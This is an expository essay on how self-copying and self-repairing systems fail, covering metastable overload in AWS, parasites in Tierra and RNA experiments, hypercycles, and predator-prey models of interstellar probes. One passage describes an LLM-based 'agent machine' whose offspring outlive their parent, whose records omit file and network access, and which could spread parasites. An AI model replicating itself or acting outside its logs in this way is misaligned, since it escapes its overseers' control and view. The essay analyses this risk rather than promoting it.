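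Limiting the number of repairs in progress can speed up recovery when a system is overloaded. Suppose a manager can renew ten leases a second and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. If 6,000 servers request renewal at once and the manager divides its time equally among them, every renewal needs 600 seconds, so none succeeds. If the manager handles 500 requests at a time, each batch takes 50 seconds and it renews all 6,000 leases in ten minutes.

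When the system is not overloaded, the same kind of limit only slows it down. In the copying model with *b* at 0.4, halving the copying rate doubles the faulty share from 10% to 20%. At the slower rate, the system would also take about 15 days instead of 6 to bring the faulty share down to 30% after an outbreak that leaves 80% of nodes faulty.

AWS ran into both sides of this problem in 2011. The restrictions that stopped the storm also kept nodes from finding the new servers engineers had added. The team had to loosen the restrictions carefully so that the new servers could join without setting off another flood of requests to the old ones. Later, the first limits on traffic to the control plane were too coarse to let the right requests through, and engineers spent a night developing finer ones. In 2025, limits were still causing errors for customers hours after the leases had returned.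 AWS now plans to set the limit on its network system according to queue length, which should restrict work only when there is a backlog.

Spare capacity allows a system to absorb many repairs at once, but it is expensive. Under the rule for safe load, a system that allows two retries per request must keep two thirds of its capacity idle. Few operators would accept that, and Huang and colleagues note that many knowingly run their systems in the vulnerable state because it is more efficient. During its 2011 outage, AWS had to physically move servers from elsewhere in the region, and it could not reuse the crashed nodes until it had recovered the data on them. It began adding substantial capacity only at about 2 a.m. on 22 April, over 14 hours after the cluster had stopped getting worse. Most volumes were back by 12:30 p.m. that day, but 0.07% of the zone's volumes could never be restored to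 a consistent state. AWS increased its reserve after the outage.

Operators most often ended metastable failures by shedding load (refusing or postponing some of the work), which they did in more than 55% of the surveyed incidents. Shedding load directly reduces the overload, but some users have their requests refused, and it is hard to know in advance how much to shed, as Twitter's repeated attempts showed. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, so that engineers can set limits before an outage.

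AWS is also limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This would contain the damage from a mistaken diagnosis, but if many machines really had failed, some of them would stay in service longer. A robot swarm could similarly allow only a few members to be out of service for repair at a time.

### A motor is not a file

The 2011 outage ended when the stuck volumes got the empty space they needed, which the nodes could fill with copies of their data. Adding empty robot frames to a swarm would not relieve a shortage of motors, because robots cannot copy a motor the way nodes copy data.

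Overload is also easier to undo in a computer system than among robots that take each other's parts. Restarting a server empties its queue without damaging the hardware. If robots damaged parts during hurried transfers, stopping the transfers would prevent further damage but would not repair those parts. The theft model with capped deliveries had the same structure as a metastable failure, because botched thefts could keep the shortage growing after a single bad week. Stopping the thefts would let deliveries catch up, but a closed stock would have no deliveries to make up the shortage.

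Physical repair is slower than software repair, which gives a supervisor more time to step in. AWS's nodes normally found space in milliseconds, while the Truss Link tetrahedron needed over six minutes to replace its walking stick. A robot can also dock with only a few others at once, which somewhat limits its repair rate.

Some of the remedies would still work. Robots that kept searching for a part that none of them had would drain their batteries and wear out their wheels, so they too should wait longer after each failed search. They could also copy the mechanics in the Nottingham model, who start a repair only if they can find every part it needs. That would keep the robots from going out of service to wait for parts that could not arrive, as the Redshift clusters did.

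The comparison applies to the robots' software without adjustment. A faulty control program could spread through a swarm by radio even if the robots never exchanged parts.

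## How parasites arise among self-copying systems

In the models of mutual repair, a fault could spread from node to node but never changed, because each node was either normal or faulty. Replicators that copy themselves with small variations can accidentally produce something worse, a variant that exploits its neighbours, multiplies faster than they do, and keeps changing as they evolve defences. Researchers have observed this among computer programs and in test tubes of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can carry instructions and, in some forms, also speed up chemical reactions.

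According to Freitas and Merkle, evolution by natural selection requires multiplication (replicators make more of their own kind), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and variation (the resemblance is imperfect). Some variants must also survive or reproduce better than others. If every copy were perfect, selection could still favour one existing type over another, but no new type could appear.

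In von Neumann's machine, variation arises when the copier makes a mistake on the tape. A real machine might also pass on changes that are not recorded on the tape. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, who pointed out that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault, even from a correct blueprint. Such a fault would pass down the generations like a mutation, and checking the tape for errors would not reveal it.

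### A copier that serves any template

Parasites can exploit a copier that doesn't check what it is copying. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, start from the simplest replicator they can imagine, a molecule with two parts. One part holds the instructions for making a copier, and the other is a signal the copier uses to recognise what to copy. In known replicators, the signal is much shorter than the instructions.

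Suppose the copier accidentally skips some of the instructions for making a copier. The shortened molecule can no longer make one, but any copier already present will still recognise it. The molecule is now a parasite, because it relies on copiers made by others and contributes none itself. The missing instructions also give it an advantage, since a shorter molecule takes less time and material to copy.

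The biologist Sol Spiegelman observed this shrinkage in 1965. *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* (Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues, 2018) recounts how he mixed RNA with its building blocks and Qβ replicase, an enzyme that copies RNA. As he repeated the process, the RNA shrank from a chain of 4,500 units to one of only 218, which became known as "Spiegelman's monster". Spiegelman supplied the enzyme himself, so the short molecules could never run out of copiers. The experiment therefore shows how strongly selection can favour shortness, but not what happens when the hosts have to make the copier themselves.

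Von Neumann's machine would be an easy target for parasites. Unless the designer added a check, it would copy a foreign tape and build from it as readily as it would from its own.

### The 45-instruction parasite

Parasites needed hosts to supply the copier in Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray built it and described the results in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). The programs compete for processor time and for space in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" starts deleting programs, usually beginning with the oldest and those that have made the most errors.

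Ray wrote only the first program, the "ancestor", which is 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, subtracts one position from the other to get its size, and reserves that much memory for an offspring. Then it calls its copying routine, which copies the program one instruction at a time.

Programs in Tierra can write only in their own memory, but they can read and run each other's code. They find code by its pattern rather than its address. A program that needs a copying routine searches outwards for the nearest pattern that marks one, and it can use that routine even if it belongs to another program.

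Tierra is designed to make copying errors, flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. One such flip changes the marker of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which is the marker for the end of the program. The altered program therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, and copies only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. But if an intact program lies within its search range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, it finds and runs that program's routine.

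At these error rates, this flip should occur about once in 5,000 to 12,500 copies of the ancestor. Each copy takes about 813 executed instructions, so the flip should first appear after roughly 4 to 10 million instructions. Ray found that parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions, presumably because other errors can produce them too.

If copying time is proportional to length and all programs get equal processor time, the parasite makes about 1.8 copies (80/45) for every copy the host makes. Ray could instead set processor time in proportion to each program's length. The parasite would then get only 45/80 of the host's time, and the two would copy at the same rate.

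The parasite runs the borrowed code on its own virtual processor, so it doesn't slow the host down. It harms the host only by competing with it, mainly for memory. The parasite is faster, but it did not crowd out the host, whose copying routine it needs. In *Ecology* (Ray, 1995), a web version of part of the same work, Ray explains that when hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copying routine. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes them and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles.

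Parasites can preserve variety. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. This is a single comparison, and Ray says only that it appears to show the effect.

### Resistance and hyper-parasites

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced at first but soon died out, whereas the same parasite could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame this resistance. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against a resistant host, and only one could persist. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin.

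Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploit the parasites in turn. One has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumps back into the hyper-parasite's own code instead of returning control to the parasite. That code loads the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on spends all its time copying the hyper-parasite.

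Hyper-parasites drove the original parasites to extinction, leaving a population of closely related programs. Shorter programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Parasitism soon returned when "cheaters" of 27 instructions appeared between these cooperating programs and captured control as it passed.

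Parasites also introduced variation by copying inaccurately and moving pieces of code between programs, perhaps because they could not distinguish living code from dead. When Ray set the mutation rate to zero for his ecological experiments, evolution continued as long as parasites were present. To stop it, he also had to require that programs produce exact copies.

Ray designed the conditions these parasites exploited, though not the parasites themselves. If programs had been able to run only their own code, the 45-instruction program could not have copied itself. Tierra is therefore good evidence that parasites arise readily where neighbours can use each other's copying machinery, but it cannot show that they arise in every system that copies itself.

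### How long a replicator can be

Some of Ray's populations died for a different reason. In two long runs, the average program grew about ten times longer while the error rate stayed the same. Both populations died shortly after the dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suggests the programs may have "melted" because few could still copy themselves accurately.

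The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the underlying limit in 1971. If a copier makes errors at a rate *u* per symbol, the chance that it copies *L* symbols without error is about *e*^(−*uL*). Suppose the best sequence makes *s* copies in the time an average mutant makes one. The best sequence can persist only if its error-free copies alone keep pace with the mutants, so *s* × *e*^(−*uL*) must be greater than 1. This gives

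*L* < ln *s* / *u*

The error threshold is the error rate at which the two sides are equal for a given length and advantage. Above it, selection can no longer preserve the sequence.

With a twofold advantage, the limit is about 693 instructions at one error per 1,000 instructions and about 1,733 at one error per 2,500. The lengths at which Ray's two communities died fall roughly in this range, but he did not measure *s*, so the agreement may be partly luck. The 80-instruction ancestor was far below the limit, and even at the higher error rate about 92% of its copies would be free of copying errors. Raising *s* fivefold, from 2 to 10, extends the limit only from 693 instructions to about 2,303, while halving the error rate always doubles it.

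The limit creates a paradox for the origin of life. Accurate copying seems to need a fairly long molecule, which can persist only if it is copied accurately. Parasites make the problem worse, because the longer the molecule is, the more copying speed a parasite can gain by being shorter.

### Breaking the hypercycle

In the 1970s, Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way around the paradox. In a hypercycle, several short replicators, each below the length limit, form a loop in which each helps to copy the next and the last helps to copy the first. Ray made something similar by hand when he cut his ancestor program into two overlapping programs of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could copy itself alone, but together they formed a stable pair.

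Amor, Montañez and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial hypercycles and their parasites*, give equations for the simplest hypercycle, with two members. A parasite can be added to show how the loop breaks. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of the two members, *P* is the number of parasites, *g* is the share of the environment's capacity still free and *d* is a common death rate, the three populations change at the rates

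*A*: *aABg* − *dA*

*B*: *bABg* − *dB*

*P*: *pPBg* − *dP*

The product *AB* means that neither member can multiply without the other. The parasite gets the same kind of help from *B* that *A* does but gives none back, so the equation for *B* has no helping term containing *P*. Parasites affect that equation only by taking up shared capacity, which lowers *g*.

*A* and *P* therefore compete for the same helper, and the ratio of *P* to *A* changes at a relative rate of (*p* − *a*)*Bg*. If *p* is even slightly greater than *a*, the parasite gradually replaces *A*. *B* then dies out because nothing helps it multiply, and the parasite dies out too. If *p* is less than *a*, the parasite disappears and the loop survives. But a parasite doesn't have to help the loop, so it can be shorter than *A* and will often multiply faster.

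A mutant can also break a longer loop while still helping one of its members. Spirov (2023), in *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, calls such mutants "short-circuit" parasites. In a loop of five, a mutant of the first member might help the fourth instead of the second. The second and third then lose their support, and the loop continues without them. According to Spirov, John Maynard Smith showed in 1979 that hypercycles are vulnerable to both kinds of parasite, which can eliminate all but one of the replicators.

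### Are parasites inevitable?

So many models have produced parasites that some biologists think no evolving replicator can avoid them. In *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites* (2016), Iranzo, Puigbò and colleagues report that models of early replicators point to this conclusion, and that compartments are the main check on parasites. In 2017, Koonin and colleagues tried to derive the same conclusion from a thought experiment.

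To be completely safe from parasites, a replicator would have to check every part of the instructions before copying them and reject any template with something missing. This check takes time and energy. When there are no parasites, variants that check less thoroughly lose nothing and copy faster, so they take over. The next parasite can then invade, so a parasite-free population is unstable even if it starts out protected.

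Their equations express the cost of defence. A defence of strength *e* divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e* and the host's by 1 + *αe*, where *α* is the relative cost to the host. If a parasite would otherwise copy *q* times as fast as the host and both decay at similar rates, the defence keeps it out only when

(1 + *e*) / (1 + *αe*) > *q*

Suppose *q* is 1.8 and *α* is 0.1. The defence then needs a strength of about 0.98, which slows the host's copying by about 9%. That is a small loss while parasites keep arriving, but without them an undefended host copies nearly 10% faster and will displace the defended one. If *α* is 0.5, the defence needs a strength of 8 and cuts the host's copying to a fifth of its normal speed. If *α* is above about 0.56, no defence is enough, because the left side cannot exceed 1/*α*.

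The argument assumes that resources are limited, that parasites keep appearing, that shorter templates copy faster, and that a mutant can lose its instructions but keep its recognition signal. It also assumes that every defence puts its host at some disadvantage and that hosts can lose defences by mutation. These assumptions are plausible for molecules. The last assumption could fail for designed machines if their builders managed to prevent heritable errors.

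The published reviews show that the weakest part of the paper is its thermodynamic argument that defence must burden a replicator. Koonin and colleagues base this argument in particular on the minimum energy needed to erase information. The reviewer Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary argument but called the thermodynamic ones "just wrong", and doubted that the paper covered every conceivable replicator. Koonin and colleagues replied that they did not claim a mathematical proof. Another reviewer, Yitzhak Pilpel, asked whether protection could add almost no burden if the recognition signal lay inside the instructions for the copier. They answered that only a complete overlap protects the replicator and that this state is unstable, but in that answer they did not explain why the protection must be a burden.

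The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on the thermodynamics, because it holds if defence has any real drawback. Evidence from nature supports it well. Nearly all cellular organisms have genetic parasites, and in most environments virus particles outnumber cells by 10 to 100 times. Koonin and colleagues name one exception, some bacteria with very small genomes that live inside other organisms. These bacteria probably lost their parasites as their genomes shrank.

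Even if parasites are inevitable, they may not wipe out their hosts. In *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018) found a model in which the two can coexist even when all the replicators mix freely. Koonin and colleagues expected parasites to destroy their hosts under that condition. Spirov explains that coexistence requires the parasite's copying to depend only on how many hosts are available, not on the general capacity of the environment. Such a parasite declines when its hosts do, much like the parasites in Tierra.

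### Starting again in small droplets

Even short-lived compartments can protect hosts from parasites. In 2016, Matsumura and colleagues tested this with a mixture of RNA molecules in tiny droplets. Some were ribozymes, which speed up a chemical reaction, and others were parasites, which don't but are copied faster. In 2018, Blokhuis and colleagues explained the result with a simple model.

Each round of the experiment has four steps. The researchers first seed each droplet with a small random sample of the RNA. Qβ replicase then copies the molecules until there are as many copies as enzyme molecules, about 2.6 million. Next, the researchers select the droplets with the preferred level of ribozyme activity. Finally, they pool the contents of these droplets and use the mixture to seed new ones.

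Small differences in speed have large effects during growth because they compound over about 21 doublings. Blokhuis and colleagues give these figures for the ribozyme and three parasites.

| Molecule | Length (units) | Doubling time (seconds) | Growth relative to the ribozyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribozyme | 362 | 25.0 | 1 |
| Parasite 1 | 245 | 20.7 | 13 |
| Parasite 2 | 223 | 17.1 | 107 |
| Parasite 3 | 129 | 14.6 | 473 |

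The last column shows how many descendants one parasite molecule has for each descendant of one ribozyme. The third parasite is just over a third of the ribozyme's length but copies only 1.7 times as fast, so copying time is not exactly proportional to length. A 1.7-fold advantage is still enough for a single parasite to overrun a droplet.

A droplet is safe only if no parasite gets into it at the start. Seeding is random, so the number of parasites per droplet follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is *k*, a share *e*^(−*k*) of droplets receive none, which is 37% when the average is one parasite per droplet and 90% when it is 0.1.

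Some of those clean droplets are also empty. If droplets receive an average of one ribozyme and one parasite each, 37% contain no parasites, but only 23% contain ribozymes and no parasites. If the researchers dilute the mixture tenfold, 90% of the droplets contain no parasites, but 82% contain no RNA. Dilution still helps because the share of RNA-containing droplets that are free of parasites rises from 27% to 48%.

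Suppose instead that each droplet receives an average of four ribozymes and one parasite, and that any parasite overruns its droplet completely. About 36% of droplets then end up full of ribozymes. If the researchers pooled all the droplets without selection, the share of ribozymes would fall from 80% to about 36% in one round. But in the model, selection keeps nearly all the active droplets and only about one in 150 of the overrun ones, so the pooled mixture is nearly 99% ribozymes.

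For such fast parasites, Blokhuis and colleagues calculated how the outcome depends on the average number of molecules a droplet starts with. If the average is below about 7, ribozymes take over from any starting mixture. Between 7 and about 149, the starting mixture determines whether ribozymes or parasites take over. Above 149, parasites always take over, because hardly any droplet starts without them. Slower parasites can be harder to eliminate, since a droplet that contains a few may still be active enough to be selected. The model predicts that ribozymes and parasites both persist when droplets start with an average of five molecules and the parasite outgrows the ribozyme tenfold.

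The experiment agreed with the main prediction. Ribozymes disappeared when Matsumura and colleagues used no droplets, and also when they used droplets but did not select among them. With selection, the ribozymes persisted, though their share fell. The last two measurements suggest the share may have been levelling off, but this is weak evidence for lasting coexistence.

In this experiment, the researchers measured the droplets and chose among them. In nature, groups with few parasites would have to survive or multiply better without anyone choosing them. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* models this case with simple cells that grow and divide without pooling their contents. The parasites made up a quarter of all genes at the start and copied 50% faster than useful genes, but they practically disappeared after about 16 generations. Each division distributes genes at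 random, so some daughter cells receive fewer parasites, and those cells grow better.

### Parasites that can reach only their neighbours

Distance can partly substitute for compartment walls in containing parasites. If replicators interact only with their neighbors, a parasite that exhausts its local hosts dies out there, while hosts elsewhere continue to multiply. Computer models had long predicted that this would protect hypercycles.

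Amor and colleagues tested the prediction with bacteria. They engineered two strains of *E. coli*, each leaking an amino acid that the other needed but could not make. Without added amino acids, neither strain grew alone, but the two grew well together. They also engineered a parasitic strain. The cooperating strains left the parasite behind when they could thrive as they spread across a surface.

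The parasite survived in harsher conditions, such as exposure to toxic chemicals. But the team had designed it to break down the antibiotic ampicillin, and it could help its neighbours when that drug was present, so whether it was a parasite depended partly on the environment. When the medium contained enough amino acids, the two cooperating strains no longer needed each other and became competitors, much as Bakker's simulated agents helped each other less once their stations could repair themselves.

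Hickinbotham and colleagues (2021) found a similar benefit of space in Stringmol, a system of programs that copy other programs. According to Spirov, early experiments without spatial structure soon ended in extinction because shorter parasites appeared almost at once. When Hickinbotham and colleagues let the programs interact only with their neighbours, many runs still failed early, but those that survived long enough to form moving waves of hosts and parasites continued for a long time.

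The hosts in these runs evolved defences. They became shorter, slowed the copying process in a way that reduced the parasites' advantage, and began to distinguish copies of themselves from parasites. Sometimes they suppressed the parasites so well that the defences were no longer useful. The hosts then lost these defences and became simpler, and new parasites appeared, a cycle that Koonin and colleagues predicted. The new parasites usually came from mutated hosts rather than older parasites, so eliminating every existing parasite would not have stopped new ones from appearing.

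Parasites can also make their hosts more capable. Avida, a successor to Tierra, lets parasites take processor time directly from their hosts. Spirov reports that Zaman and colleagues (2014) found that hosts that evolved alongside such parasites developed more complex functions than hosts that evolved without them. Spirov also reports that in laboratory experiments with replicating molecules, parasites helped turn simple host populations into networks of cooperating replicators, each with its own parasites. Such diversity is welcome in a study of early life, but an engineer who needs a predictable machine population might consider it a failure.

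### A program that builds its successors

Some self-copying software is now far more elaborate than Tierra's. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an "agent machine" built around a large language model. The machine follows von Neumann's plan, using a written description of itself as the tape. The language model writes new programs, and a compiler accepts those that pass its tests. The machine adds these to its description and passes them on to its offspring, which run as separate processes and can outlive their parent.

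Dalek therefore has multiplication, heredity and variation. Xie claims that it can maintain, change, reproduce and organise itself, and presents the machine's own records as evidence. Parasites are not among the paper's stated aims or contributions, so its results should not be taken as evidence that such machines are free of them. Xie's demonstration runs to a third generation, whereas Tierra's random bit flips took thousands of copies to produce a parasite. But a language model writes whole programs at a time, so it could produce a parasite in a single step.

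Whether a parasite could spread among Daleks would depend on what their constructors accept. Xie's design allows one machine to send a description to another over a network. If the receiving machine built whatever it received, it would be as open to exploitation as a host in Tierra. The machine's records might not show all of this exploitation, because they leave out its components' direct access to files and networks.

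### Copying work and body parts

All these parasites take copying work or processor time, but none takes a part out of its host. A host in Tierra still has its copying routine after a parasite runs it, and a ribozyme in a droplet loses only its share of the enzyme and building blocks.

A mechanical version of this parasitism would harm the host more directly. Suppose a robot had lost the instructions for its constructor and got a neighbour's constructor to build its offspring. In Tierra, host and parasite can run the same routine at the same time, each on its own processor, but a physical constructor can build only one machine at a time. While it built the parasite's offspring, it could not build its owner's, and it might also use up the owner's materials. The owner would still keep all its motors, though, and could return to its own work afterwards.

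A robot that removes a working motor from its neighbour disables the neighbour at once, which makes it more like a predator than like any of these parasites. We can learn little about this behaviour from experiments with replicators, because the replicators' raw materials are simple and usually plentiful. Each of Matsumura's droplets, for example, contained about ten billion molecules of every building block the RNA needed.

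A dead program in Tierra is something like a hulk. When the reaper deletes a program, it frees the memory but leaves the old code in place, and parasites appear unable to distinguish dead code from living code. Any number of parasites could therefore run a dead program's copying routine until a new program overwrote it, whereas each motor in a robot hulk can be taken only once.

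## Predator and prey models of self-replicating probes

Astronomers trying to explain why nobody has found an alien space probe have asked whether self-replicating machines would come to consume one another. Their work on this question is all argument or mathematical modelling, because there are no probes to observe.

Self-replicating probes would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or small moon, build several copies of themselves and send the copies on to further stars. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), such probes could spread through the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Other estimates run to 300 million years, still short compared with the age of the galaxy.

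### Tipler's inference and the reply

In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed, their colonists would already be here. The physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating machines. Ornstein (1982) noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that this avoids the cost of keeping humanoids alive and their fragility. Tipler first published his case in 1980 and summarised it in *Physics Today* in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (Tipler, 1981). He argued that one civilisation with one working probe would be enough to fill the galaxy, and that the probes would carry on even if their makers died out. Since we see no probes, he concluded that no such civilisation exists.

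Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would release self-replicating probes. They feared that a copying error might turn the probes against their makers' home, or remove the limits on their growth, so that they converted all the matter in the galaxy into more probes (summarised in Wiley, 2011, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*).

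This reply is weak because it requires every civilisation to be prudent. Ellery (2022) makes this objection in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* and adds that the technology is too useful for every civilisation to forgo. Tipler had conceded the danger in his original paper and suggested designing probes so that a badly copied one would not work at all.

Wiley argues that the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be small, about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. He reasons that reaching every star takes about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. But this assumes that copying a probe is no more likely to go wrong than dividing a cell, which nobody can know about a machine that does not exist. The estimate also counts only one probe per star. If probes wore out and needed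 replacing, copying would have to continue for as long as the network lasted.

Ellery notes that nobody has mapped the solar system in enough detail to rule out probes. NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of one when it visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt. But finding human-sized objects on the 10,000 or so most promising asteroids would take images with a resolution of 10 cm.

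### Why predators need not wipe out their prey

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed a different explanation. Copying errors might produce probes that prey on other probes, and these predators might keep the total number low. To test the idea, later authors used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, they change at the rates

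prey: *αx* − *βxy*

predators: *δxy* − *γy*

Prey multiply at rate *α*. Encounters between the two groups are proportional to *xy*, and they remove prey at rate *β* and add predators at rate *δ*. Predators die at rate *γ*. Both numbers stay constant when

*x* = *γ*/*δ* and *y* = *α*/*β*

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) uses the values *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.2. With probes counted in thousands, the equilibrium is 2,000 prey and 2,000 predators. If there are 3,000 of each instead, prey at first gain 3,000 per unit of time and lose 4,500, so their number falls. Predators gain 900 and lose 600, so theirs rises. When prey drop below 2,000, predators die faster than they multiply, and the prey recover once predators also drop below 2,000. The cycle then repeats, with the prey swinging between about 550 and 4,900 and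 the predators between about 1,200 and 3,100.

Predators in this model starve before they can eat the last prey. The equilibrium number of prey depends only on the predators' traits, so if the prey copied themselves twice as fast, there would still be 2,000 prey at equilibrium, but 4,000 predators.

A known flaw in the equations is that they allow the number of prey to fall to a tiny fraction of one animal or probe and then recover, whereas a real population would have died out.

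### Forgan's galaxy

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) applies these equations to a network of 500 stars. Each star has its own prey and predators, and probes migrate between stars along a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the stars with the smallest total length. The tree has no loops, so both kinds of probe have only one route between any two stars, fewer than real probes would have.

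The prey are the original probes, which build copies from raw material. The predators come from a line of probes that copying errors have altered so much that they treat the originals as material to consume. Forgan did not model the errors themselves, but introduced the predators at the first star. They eat only other probes. The equations for each star have the form

prey: *αx*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *βxy* + arrivals − departures

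predators: *δxy* − *γy* + arrivals − departures

The new term *K* is the number of prey that a star's resources can support. If *K* is 10,000 in the worked example and migration is ignored, the prey level off at 10,000 without predators. With predators, the equilibrium is 2,000 prey and 1,600 predators, and the swings gradually die away instead of repeating for ever. Predation cuts the number of prey by 80% but does not come close to wiping them out. For one set of Forgan's own values, the equations for a single star balance at about 1,000 prey and 450 predators.

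The full simulation gave a similar result. Populations rose and fell at first and then settled, while large numbers of prey spread through the network. Forgan concluded that predators could not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none. He also considered predators that eat one another, and did not expect them to change this. The conclusion is convincing for Lotka–Volterra predators, because they depend on plentiful prey and the silence can be explained only if almost no probes remain.

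### Predators that can still mine

Foxes cannot live on grass, but a predatory probe might still be able to live on rock. It would descend from machines that mined asteroids, and an error that made it attack its relatives would be unlikely to destroy its mining equipment at the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the predators their own supply of raw material, with a growth rate *A*, and let a small share *B* of the prey turn into predators:

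prey: *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

predators: *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

With *A* at 0.95, *B* at 0.01 and the other values as before, predators multiply at a net rate of at least 0.75 even if they catch nothing. Prey decline whenever there are more than 1,980 predators, and since nothing stops the predators from increasing, the prey die out. The result depends on *A* being greater than *γ*. It holds even if *B* is zero, so a single mutation would be enough.

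The galaxy then fills with predators instead of the original probes. Chen and colleagues expect each new type of predator to replace the last. The builders would lose their whole original fleet, but the galaxy would still be full of probes, so predation would not explain why we have not seen any.

Which of the two models is more accurate depends on what the predators lose as they evolve. The parasites in Tierra were short because they had lost their copying routine. If raiding were easy, a predator that dropped its heavy mining gear could carry less mass and copy itself faster, and selection might favour it. *A* would then fall below *γ*, the predators would depend on their prey again, and the prey would survive. This scenario is an inference from simpler replicators, and neither model includes it.

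Chen's model also leaves out distance, so every predator can meet every prey. Wiley had earlier pointed out that predators have to catch their prey, which would be almost impossible between stars. If the original probes spread outwards in a growing disk and a predator appears inside it, its descendants form a smaller disk that cannot overtake the probes leaving on the far side. They can only cut off a region behind them, which Wiley calls a "predator shadow". If enough predators arose all around the home star, they could enclose the original probes, but other civilisations' probes might still fill the gaps. Once the original probes reached the edge of the galaxy, they could no longer outrun the predators, and sufficiently deadly ones would eventually eliminate them. Chen's result is therefore a better guide to probes crowded around one star than to a fleet that is still expanding.

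### Copies that get worse

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposed that the probes would stop working after a number of generations. His argument comes from a problem that biologists raised in the 1960s. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which contain proteins made by older ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level, and living cells normally stay above that accuracy.

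A probe would also use its tools to make the next probe's tools, so slight errors in cutting, welding or weighing could build up even if the computer's plans remained perfect. This is a different problem from the error threshold, which concerns errors in the instructions.

In Kowald's toy model, a probe of generation *n* works at a fraction *S* of its original quality, and building the next one takes *T* years:

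*S* = *q*^*n*

*T* = *k* / (*S* − *S*_d)

Here *q* is the share of quality that survives each copying, *S*_d is the quality at which copying fails, and *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald assumed a 5% loss per generation, failure at 10% of the original quality, and a *k* of 425, so that the first copies take about 500 years. He also assumed that stars are 5 light years apart and that each journey takes 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. Copying fails after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light years.

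The 5% loss is arbitrary, and the range is roughly inversely proportional to it. A 1% loss would allow about 230 generations and a range of about 1,150 light years. A 0.1% loss would extend the range to about 11,500 light years, still much less than the galaxy's diameter of about 100,000 light years.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe above the critical accuracy. He argues that they would have no reason to, because high accuracy slows copying and results from distant stars would arrive long after the builders had died. This explains why many civilisations might settle for short-lived probes. But he applies it to all of them, so his argument has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's, since a single civilisation that cared about the distant future would be an exception.

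Ellery replied that error-correcting codes could make copying as accurate as the designers wanted. These codes protect the plans, but the errors in Kowald's argument come from the tools. A better solution would be for each probe to check its tools against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Probes could then reject bad tools, though this would require the time and equipment that Kowald describes.

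Ellery also thinks that predators are unlikely to evolve because filling the galaxy takes so few generations. If every probe makes two copies and continues operating, the number of probes triples each generation and reaches about 280 billion after 24. But this calculation ignores distance. Ellery's first journeys take 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each covers 10 light years, and 24 of them would reach only 240 light years from home. Crossing the galaxy in hops of that length would take about 10,000 generations, which gives predators and worn tools far more opportunity to appear.

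### Is another probe worth eating?

The predator models assume that one probe can make good use of another. This is more plausible if raw material is hard to process. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) argues that the hardest part of replication is the one usually dismissed in a phrase about mining local material. Industry on Earth uses gravity, water and air to concentrate ore, and an asteroid has little or none of these. Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and making those linings takes another furnace. A captured probe would already contain refined metal, precision bearings and working chips.

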